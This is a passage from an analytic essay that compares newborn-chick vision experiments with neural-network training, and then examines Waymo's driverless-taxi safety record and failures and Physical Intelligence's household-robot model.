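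The images had no labels, so the networks needed another source of correction. Some of them used time, by a method that Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) describe in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* The network turns the image at moment $t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, and training lowers

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

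Here "sim" measures how alike two lists are, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.5. The top of the fraction covers the next two images, about 300 milliseconds of experience, and the bottom covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose there are 102 of these. If the network treats them all as equally similar to the current one, the fraction is 2/102 and the loss is 3.9. If it gives the next two a similarity of 1 and the other hundred a similarity of 0, the loss falls to about 2.1. The network therefore learns to treat views that follow one another as views of the same thing, without being told what an object is.

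To score a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. They then tested the classifier on viewing angles it had not been trained on. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows some results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. This design builds in some information about how images are organised.

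| Convolutional network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network did fairly well before training because its extra layers gave it more built-in structure. The smaller networks learned more and then performed about as well or better. Transformers, which lack this built-in spatial structure, also matched or exceeded the chicks after training. Nearly all the networks that used time as a learning signal did well and poorly on the same viewing angles as the chicks.

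Chicks also fail at some kinds of object recognition. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. An animal with a general, inherited ability to recognise shapes would presumably have recognised both.

### How fair was the comparison?

In the main test, Pandey and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 angle ranges, which gave the networks help that the chicks never had. They therefore also trained it on a single range and tested it on the other 11. Scores fell but stayed well above chance.

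They also ran a test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures of the imprinted object from the frozen network's output, then compared its errors on the imprinted and unfamiliar objects. The errors were larger for the unfamiliar object with the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, as expected if the networks recognised the imprinted object. But the difference was small. Even for the convolutional network, which did best, the reported statistics imply a gap of only about a quarter of the normal variation between images. This supports the claim that the networks learned something useful without labels, but it falls far short of showing that they could choose the right screen as reliably as a chick.

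The amount of training is also hard to compare. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick gets about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in its first week, assuming that an animal's visual system takes in ten images a second and that a newborn sleeps half the time. The networks had at most 80,000 images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The networks therefore needed far less experience than the chicks if one counts distinct images, and somewhat more if one counts presentations. By either count, they did not need the enormously greater experience that people usually have in mind when they call networks data-hungry.

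A more important difference is that the networks didn't have to decide where to look. The researchers programmed the virtual camera to cross the chamber with the object in the centre of its view, then stop and turn in every direction. A chick has to explore on its own and then walk to the right screen.

### When the networks had to move

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, had already given networks control of a body. They put 312 simulated agents into copies of the chambers. Each agent could see, turn, and move forwards or backwards, and it learned by reinforcement, coming to repeat actions that brought rewards. The rewards came from one of three curiosity algorithms inside the agent. Each agent had a million time steps to learn.

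The agents did much worse than the chicks. Given a choice between the imprinted object and a blank screen, chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and agents spent 59%. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. In the harder test with two objects, 87% of the chicks recognised their own object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which often looked more like what they had seen in training. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* reports an even wider gap. After being raised with one object on one background, all the chicks recognised it on new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks did.

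This is good evidence for the inheritance claim in one respect. The chicks turned out much alike, while the agents varied widely even though they had identical designs and were raised in identical rooms. Pak and colleagues suggest that evolved brains contain developmental programs that lead nearly every individual to a useful result.

But the agents' vision probably didn't cause the failure. Pak and colleagues point out that similar visual networks had learned to recognise these objects from any angle, and they suspect the parts that handle memory, decisions and action. The rewards are an obvious candidate, because all three algorithms rewarded novelty, whereas an imprinted chick wants to be near something familiar. An agent that has learned to seek novelty has a reason to prefer a moving object to a blank screen, but no clear reason to prefer its own object to another moving one, so it would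 fail the test even if it could tell the two apart perfectly.

If so, the chicks had an advantage over the agents largely because they inherited a goal. "Stay near the first thing you saw moving" is simple enough for a genome to encode or a programmer to write as a reward. Pak and colleagues didn't test agents with that kind of reward, so whether it would close the gap is still a guess.

### What experience has to contain

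In later studies, the team trained networks on different views. One experiment raised chicks with a single object whose two faces differed in colour and shape, and the chicks still came to group new objects by shape. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on simulated views of the chicks' chamber. The transformers grouped objects by colour before training, but all except the smallest grouped them by shape afterwards, even though their training views showed only one object.

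They stopped doing so when the researchers shuffled the images, and mostly learned only a partial sensitivity to shape when the camera couldn't turn its head or jumped from place to place. In one size of transformer, 9 of 10 extra networks learned shape from full exploration, but only 4 of 10 did when the camera could no longer move closer or further away. This gives some support to the body claim, because a body that moves around produces the varied, continuous views that these networks need. But a recording of such views worked just as well, and the network itself never moved.

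Convolutional networks learned shape in all these conditions except when the images were shuffled. Their built-in spatial structure made up for the missing views. In these experiments, inherited structure and experience could partly substitute for each other, as in the table above, where the network with the most structure gained least from training.

The transformers also had help, since they learned shape only if the software sometimes removed or altered the colours in the images. Using video from cameras worn by people, Pandey and colleagues found that a filter imitating the human retina, which detects colour mainly in a small central area, could replace these alterations. Such a filter may not explain how chicks learn shape, because their retinas contain more colour-sensitive cells than ours do.

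During prenatal development, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of edges and the later ones to shape, and each successive layer drew on a wider area of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features. None of them appeared in the transformers when the researchers scrambled the order of the waves.

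The experiment shows that retinal waves and a general learning method are enough to organise a visual system, but brains may still do it another way. Pandey and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that there is no need to give genes a central role. Genes also build the retina that produces the waves, so an animal inherits a way to generate its own training data before it can see. That inheritance is valuable and would easily fit through Zador's bottleneck.

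Justin Wood has changed his mind about the 2013 result. He and his co-authors now think chicks inherit a powerful general ability to learn from sequences of views, and that recognition follows from it. But another of his papers, written with Ullman and colleagues, suggests the opposite. It concerns the expectation that objects still exist when they are out of sight, and is discussed in *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the paper's title, this expectation in newborn chicks is "robust against opposing evidence". If chicks keep it when their own experience contradicts it, they can't have learned it from that experience. A network could still learn it from ordinary scenes, in which hidden objects persist.

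### Animals and ghosts

Engineers who build language models have a similar debate. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning, general methods that improve with more computing power, beat knowledge that people build in by hand. He disagrees with the many researchers who take language models as proof of this. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarises his criticism that people shape these models at every stage, from the text to the fine-tuning and the rewards. He wants agents that learn as animals do, continually, by acting and out of curiosity. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, the company he co-founded to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

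Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts much of the criticism but doubts that animals are a good model. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he points out that a baby zebra runs within minutes of birth because evolution has already set up its brain. A network that began with random weights would only make the zebra's muscles twitch. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, so engineers start from what people have written. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". He thinks the result is less like an animal than a ghost, a statistical distillation of human documents.

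The chick experiments count against a strict reading of Sutton's position, because a chick learns so much from its own experience only after evolution has given it eyes, a way of learning and a reason to stay near the object. In the 2024 study, Pandey and colleagues also trained some networks on video from cameras that adults had worn during everyday activities, then gave them the chicks' recognition test. These networks did about as well as the ones trained in the chamber, though some methods worked better with one kind of video and some with the other. An agent can therefore learn at least this ability from views that somebody else collected.

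Karpathy's comparison has its own weakness, because pretraining and evolution pass on different things. Evolution passes on a small set of rules for growing a brain that can learn, while pretraining passes on a complete set of weights. Zador identifies this as the main difference between inheritance in brains and the reuse of trained networks. Pope makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which is about whether AI might suddenly leap ahead as humanity did. A generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, and most of what it learned is lost when it dies. People save part of it by teaching and writing, and language models get this part. Pretraining is thus a poor copy of evolution, but it gives a model much that evolution could not, such as medical knowledge.

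Training on human text teaches unevenly, since people rarely write down what everyone already knows from seeing and handling things. The learning also stops when training ends. In an interview with Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel names continual learning as one of the things AI systems lack. Some animal learning stops too. Chicks stop learning about their imprinted object after the first few days, though they keep learning about everything else. This is why Pak and colleagues froze their agents' weights before the test.

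### Evolving the body as well

In *Where the bitter lesson ends* (2024), George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma, notes that human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones, so a driving program shouldn't either. He then asks why engineers should hard-code even the things that are in DNA instead of evolving a driving agent, since evolution is itself a kind of search.

In 2021 Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford University tried this on a small scale by evolving simulated creatures with limbs. Each creature's network learned from scratch to control its body. The creatures that performed best after learning had offspring with slightly altered bodies. The offspring inherited none of the learning, so progress could pass between generations only through the shape of the body, an even narrower bottleneck than Zador's. Over the generations, evolution produced bodies that were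 easier to learn to control, and descendants quickly learned skills that early creatures had learned slowly. Biologists call this a Baldwin effect. Creatures whose bodies had evolved on rough ground with objects to push also tended to learn new tasks better than those whose bodies had evolved on flat ground.

In 2023 a group that included Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard found a faster method. Their program designed a walking robot in under a minute on an ordinary computer. It needed only a few attempts because it calculated how each change to the body would affect the robot's speed, much as backpropagation does for a network's weights. The group then built the robot out of rubber. These creatures and their tasks are simple, and nobody has evolved anything like a driver this way. Still, an artificial agent can have an evolved body, and engineers can sometimes reach a good design without evolving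 it.

### A limit or a head start

None of these experiments has found a limit on what networks can learn, meaning an ability that newborn animals have and that no network could acquire with any amount of data and built-in structure. Object recognition looked like a candidate in 2013, but networks have since learned a good part of it from views of the same room. The networks with simulated bodies failed badly, but they were small and had been trained on an unsuitable goal. Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since made the first claim out of date, and their design resembles a brain only loosely.

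Language models have needed far more data than children to learn language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by its early teens, while the largest models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Evolution may account for much of that difference by giving children brains that are ready to learn a language. The chick results show that the difference isn't equally large for every ability, but they come from a white box with one object in it and may not apply to a setting as complex as a street.

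How much this matters depends on how much data there is. A model with trillions of words to learn from can do well even if it learns inefficiently, but an inefficient learner will struggle with situations as rare as the flooded junction with the officer. If a person can handle such a case without having seen one before and a network needs a thousand examples, the network will fail until someone supplies them, even though it could learn the case.

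## Driverless taxis in ordinary and unusual traffic

The largest public record of an artificial agent acting outside controlled settings comes from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. By June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in those areas. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and sometimes several cars did so on the same day.

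### From sensors to steering

Each car has a detailed map of the streets it serves, along with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The software repeats three tasks many times a second. Perception turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, such as a van, a cyclist and a green signal, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates what each may do next. For example, the cyclist will probably go straight on but might turn. Planning compares possible paths and picks one that makes progress without hitting anything or breaking a traffic rule. The predictions need to hold for only a few seconds, because the software keeps correcting the plan as new sensor readings arrive.

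When a situation is difficult or uncommon, the car can contact a staff member elsewhere. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says the person supplies extra information about the surroundings while the software keeps driving. The safety record therefore depends partly on human judgement. Remote assistance also helps to locate faults, because if the helper can tell from the camera images what the car should do, the car had the information it needed and misread it.

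### Three crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo (2026) reported that in the 220 million miles its cars drove up to the end of March, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any reported injury, than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company's online dashboard, which now includes the miles to June, shows reductions of 95% and 82%.

A large percentage can rest on very few events, so it is worth recovering the counts. The dashboard gives 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82%. The number expected from human drivers is therefore

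$$\frac{55}{0.9482} \approx 58,$$

which leaves 3 that actually happened. Three is a small number and could easily have been one or six by luck. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and an observed count of 3 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the usual 95% range). Dividing by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the reduction lies between roughly 85% and 99%. That is a wide range, but even the low end is a big improvement.

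The March figures imply about 50 expected crashes and 3 observed, so the next 50 million miles added about eight expected crashes and no observed ones. The observed count may still rise because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and some reports arrive late.

For injuries of any severity, the counts are much larger, with about 1,024 expected and 183 observed. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash:

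| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's cars do extremely well at intersections, where drivers have to judge what other people are about to do. Their weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of their total. The dashboard doesn't show which vehicle was in front. A taxi waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it, but one that stops unexpectedly may make such a crash more likely.

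### Who counts as the human driver

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the taxis operate, leaving out freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, because crash rates differ so much from place to place. The resulting benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix.

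They also count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because Waymo's own figures do. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by total miles and comparing the result with Waymo's rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The injury benchmark includes an adjustment for unreported crashes that favours Waymo. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the benchmark raises the recorded human rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The serious-injury benchmark is not adjusted this way.

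Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, applied these methods to the first 56.7 million miles in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Peer reviewers therefore examined the method and the earlier data, but Waymo produced the later totals itself using the same method. Other researchers can check those totals because Waymo must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and publishes the list it used. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions.

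Critics point out that the taxis stay on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, that there have been too few serious crashes for precise estimates, and that most of the studies come from the company or its partners. Quartz summarises these objections from the *Los Angeles Times*. The figures don't show how the cars would do on an unmapped country road, and they don't yet cover enough miles for a separate conclusion about deaths.

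The benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that a program can match an alert person. Waymo would like to compare its cars with alert, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. If they had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, the expected number would be 29, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% lower.

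Anyone who thinks a fitted model can't cope with city traffic has to explain these numbers. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that driving on mapped streets is narrow AI, which they never ruled out. But streets full of people are among the complex systems that such models supposedly couldn't handle.

### The night the signals went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals across much of the city stopped working. Waymo's taxis stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets, adding to the jams, and the company suspended its service that evening. Human drivers took turns crossing the junctions without outside help.

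Waymo explained afterwards that its cars were already programmed to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had passed through more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they had interpreted the situation correctly, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came too late.

Suppose each of 1,000 driverless taxis requests help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. About eight members of staff are then busy at any time. If the traffic signals fail and each taxi requests help every five minutes, the service needs 200. Checking with staff works well when the signals are out at one junction, but there are too few staff to answer when they are out across half the city.

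Waymo's cars had no information that the dark signal in front of them was part of a citywide failure. People infer this from dark shop windows or hear it on the radio. This is a good example of the relevance problem, since drivers don't normally look at shop windows to decide how to cross a road. But Waymo supplied the missing fact with an ordinary engineering change, sending the cars information about widespread power cuts so that they could cross with fewer checks. Only another blackout of similar size would test the change properly.

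### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. In 2025 a Waymo taxi in Georgia stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the taxi passed in front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and then drove down the other side past the stop arm.

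School buses are a predictable part of traffic. They are painted yellow, follow a timetable and are covered by their own traffic law. Yet a software release of 20 August, which reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, could cause its driverless taxis to make mistakes around them. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to make way.

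This was a fault in judgement, and an odd one by human standards. People also pass school buses illegally, often enough that Waymo's safety board looked at the figures before deciding on a recall, but they do it because they are impatient or haven't noticed. Hardly anyone stops correctly and then drives past the children out of consideration for the bus. The software weighed two sensible aims without reliably putting the more important one first, and a change to one component shifted the balance between them.

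Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated the software in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November to correct it. The company told regulators that the cars now did better than people around school buses, but the violations continued. Topka (2025), writing to Waymo on the regulator's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it.

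The update may have fixed the mistake it was written for without fixing others that can lead a car to pass a school bus illegally, such as missing a stop arm hidden behind a truck or misjudging which side of a divided road it is on. Still, this is the least flattering case for Waymo, because the situation is common, the rule is clear, and a year of engineering had not solved the problem.

### Floods

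On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on. Perception had worked, but the software gave the hazard too little weight.

Waymo could not immediately teach its cars to judge deep water, so from the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when flooding was likely. It called this an interim remedy and said it was working on a final one.

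On 18 November, a storm forced Waymo to stop its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., even though it had followed the forecasts and reduced the number of cars on the road in advance. The service was still off at 3 p.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists one taxi blocking the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. The spring restrictions concerned faster roads, so they would not necessarily have kept a car away from Oak and Cole, an ordinary city corner.

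People drown every year after driving into floodwater, even though they have more to lose than a taxi does. This counts against one possible defence of the self-maintenance claim, that an animal would have turned back because it has something to lose. Two stranded taxis are also weak evidence that the cars are worse than people in a flood without a count of the human drivers who got stuck that morning. The difference was clearer afterwards, when people kept driving round the water, street by street, while Waymo withdrew every car for hours. Withdrawing is a good way to avoid harm, but it meant that the agent did not do the job.

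### Closed freeway lanes

The taxis began using freeways more recently, and fixes failed most plainly there. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

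NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

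Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a taxi on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the taxi to slow it down.

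From 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and notes that these came after the corrective steps that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips everywhere else too, and on 19 November it filed a recall without yet having a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

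Roadworks fit Landgrebe and Smith's expectations best of all these cases. The road changes overnight, each set of cones is laid out a little differently, and a network trained on ordinary roads has to detect that the usual rules no longer apply. Waymo has compared its first 220 million miles to more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, while a learner driver recognises a coned-off lane after a few lessons, if not before the first.

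Two things weaken the case for a permanent limit. The taxis had driven comparatively little on freeways, so those 250 lifetimes are mostly experience of city streets. Some of the failures also involved scheduled closures, which a car could have had on its map without being able to interpret traffic cones. Two attempts to fix the problem have failed in about seven months, which is enough to show that it is hard and to justify keeping the cars off freeways for now, but not that no engineer can solve it.

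### When the officer disappears from view

The second November recall again concerned an officer directing traffic at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a crash in which a taxi followed an officer's directions and then collided after something briefly blocked the officer from view. A car that had stopped for a hand signal might not stay stopped, and Waymo addressed this fault across its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

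So the car could recognise an officer and obey a gesture that overrides the ordinary signals, which sounds like the hardest part of the task. It failed to keep obeying the order to stop when a bus passed between it and the officer, something a person would hardly count as a separate skill. The car may well have kept track of the hidden officer and lost only the instruction, so its failure doesn't establish that it lacks an inherited ability like that of newborn chicks, which seem to expect that hidden objects still exist. Either way, a program can store an instruction to wait, and engineers can decide what should cancel it.

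Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A month is too short to tell whether the repair has worked, especially since the school-bus update also seemed to work at first.

### How both records can be true

A crash rate is an average over everything the cars do, and ordinary driving dominates it. Let $p$ be the share of miles that involve some unusual situation. The overall rate is then

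$$R = (1-p)\,r_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,r_{\text{unusual}}.$$

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. If 0.67 is their rate in ordinary driving, but one mile in 10,000 is unusual and their rate there is a hundred times the human benchmark, or 377 per million miles, the unusual miles would add only 0.04 to the overall rate. It would rise to 0.71, still 81% below the human benchmark. A safety record as good as Waymo's therefore can't rule out terrible performance in rare situations.

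Most of the failures described here add nothing to the rate. A taxi stuck across a dark junction counts only if another vehicle hits it. If a driver swerves to avoid the taxi and hits someone else, the crash doesn't count, because police records of human crashes leave out vehicles that made no contact and Waymo follows the same rule. The comparison also excludes the freeway incidents. By contrast, in January 2026 a taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, and that one crash adds more to the injury figures than all of the year's closed lanes and stranded taxis combined.

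This weighting is mostly right for people on the pavement, since an injury is worse than a traffic jam, but it leaves out most of the evidence about whether an artificial agent can handle unusual situations. A better measure would also count the minutes that cars blocked roads, the times the police had to intervene, and the hours when the service shut down because conditions were too difficult. The shutdowns matter because a company can improve its crash rate by keeping its cars off the road in bad weather, while the human benchmark includes people who had to drive to work in that weather.

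### One driver in thousands of cars

Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they share its gaps, and a single event can expose the same gap in many cars at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, about one taxi blocks a road each day and few people notice. If all the taxis share one cause, they all stop on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average is the same in both cases, but the shared cause creates a much bigger problem because tow trucks, remote staff and police can deal with one stalled car but not with a thousand at once.

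The real cases lie between these extremes. Seven cars entered the same kind of closure on one day in May, and the blackout stopped many at once. Shared software also makes the Poisson range for serious crashes harder to interpret. The range assumes that crashes happen independently, but a bad release could cause several in a week. It also describes only the software that has been driving so far and may not apply to the next version. The August 2025 release, for example, introduced a fault around school buses that earlier versions had not shown.

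Repairs spread in the same way. In twelve days, Waymo changed how 3,067 cars behaved around school buses. If a correction works, every car has it, including cars that have never encountered the situation. Organisms can't pass on what they have learned so directly, so an artificial origin is an advantage in this respect.

The advantage depends on finding the right correction. Waymo has changed its software quickly, but has taken longer to stop the behaviour those changes were meant to fix. It has often relied on keeping its cars out of situations they could not yet handle, such as floods and freeways. That is sensible engineering for a taxi company, which can choose where and when it operates.

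## Robots in homes they have not seen before

Unlike a taxi, a household robot has to handle nearly everything it works on. If competence needs a body, artificial agents should struggle with housework more than with almost any other job. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, writing that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

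Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills so well that people use them without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because people are still bad at it, so a computer can outperform them without being very good. On this account, the older a skill is, the harder it should be to engineer.

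Moravec's paradox still describes AI fairly well. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, wrote that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity. According to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), humanoid robots can do backflips, while many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. The paradox doesn't explain why backflips came first, since jumping and landing are also ancient skills. The reason may be that backflips are easier to practise in simulation. A backflip involves little besides the robot's own body and a flat floor, which engineers can simulate well enough for the robot to practise in software. Picking up a glass is harder to simulate because the glass may be wet, full, or closer to the edge than it looks.

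This suggests a rival explanation, that machines become good at whatever people have recorded or can simulate. People have written down a lot of reasoning but almost nothing about how hard to grip a glass. Both explanations fit most of what machines can and can't do today, but if the rival explanation is right, robots should improve quickly once somebody collects enough recordings.

### Sensing and acting first

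In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", Rodney Brooks pointed out that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, and that writing is only a few thousand years old. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them well enough to survive. He therefore argued that engineers should build complete but simple creatures first, then add abilities.

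His own robots worked in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers kept working whatever happened in the higher ones. The robot had no internal map that could go out of date, and could look at its surroundings again instead.

AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that everyone, himself included, had expected them to need. One can reply that the models gained this experience indirectly, through text written by people who had it. If manual skills can be learned in a similar way, a robot could learn housework from people's movements.

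### From camera images to motor commands

Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose models for robots, takes roughly this approach. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a model that controls a robot with wheels, two arms, four cameras and simple pincers for hands. They began with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it could recognise a pillow before it had moved one. They then trained it on recordings that pair what a robot's cameras saw with how its joints moved, mostly while a person operated the robot.

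When someone tells the finished robot to clean the bedroom, the model first writes itself a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then works out a movement. In symbols, with slightly simplified notation,

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, g) = \pi(s \mid o, g)\;\pi(a \mid o, s)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot senses, $g$ is the general instruction, $s$ is the smaller instruction and $a$ is the movement. Each $\pi$ is a probability that the network assigns. The movement depends on the general instruction only through the smaller one, so the part that moves the arms doesn't need to be given the reason for moving the pillow.

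Producing the movement is harder than it sounds, because there are usually several good ones. People pick up a mug from the left or from the right. A network that averaged their movements would reach for the middle and knock the mug over. The model avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software blends a recorded movement $a$ with random numbers $\omega$:

$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

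The network receives the blend and learns to predict the difference between the random numbers and the real movement. If the recording has a joint at 30 degrees, the random number is 80 and $\tau$ is one half, the blend is 55 and the network must learn to predict the full difference of 50. In use, the model starts from random numbers alone and corrects them in ten small steps. Some starting points lead to the left-hand grip and others to the right-hand one, but few should lead to something in between.

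The model sends the robot new target positions 50 times a second. A later version plans about a second of movement at a time, carries out at most half of it, and then plans again from new images. Because it replans so often, it doesn't have to predict very far ahead.

### More homes in the training data

Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including robots fixed to tables, laboratory robots and captioned pictures from the web. Black and colleagues then tested the robot in three homes that were not in the data. It had to put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, mostly in two to five minutes, and it tried each task ten times in each home.

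Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot succeeded fairly consistently in unfamiliar homes, by a generous standard that gave half marks for moving half the dishes. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two of the company's founders, puts the success rate in such homes at 50% to 80%. Earlier methods had managed almost nothing without data from the home itself. The founders wanted a success rate of 98% or 99% before selling robots to consumers.

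Black and colleagues also tested how much the variety of homes mattered. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, but gave each version the same number of examples so any improvement would come from variety, not quantity. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

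The robot still made mistakes in the unfamiliar rooms, but about as many as a robot that had practised in them, so unfamiliarity was no longer the main problem. If the particular, unrepeatable details of a real home made fitted models fail, the model that had already been trained on those details should have done clearly better.

The robot had more difficulty picking out kinds of object that were not in its training data. It got better at this too, but more slowly than with familiar kinds.

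### New tasks in new kitchens

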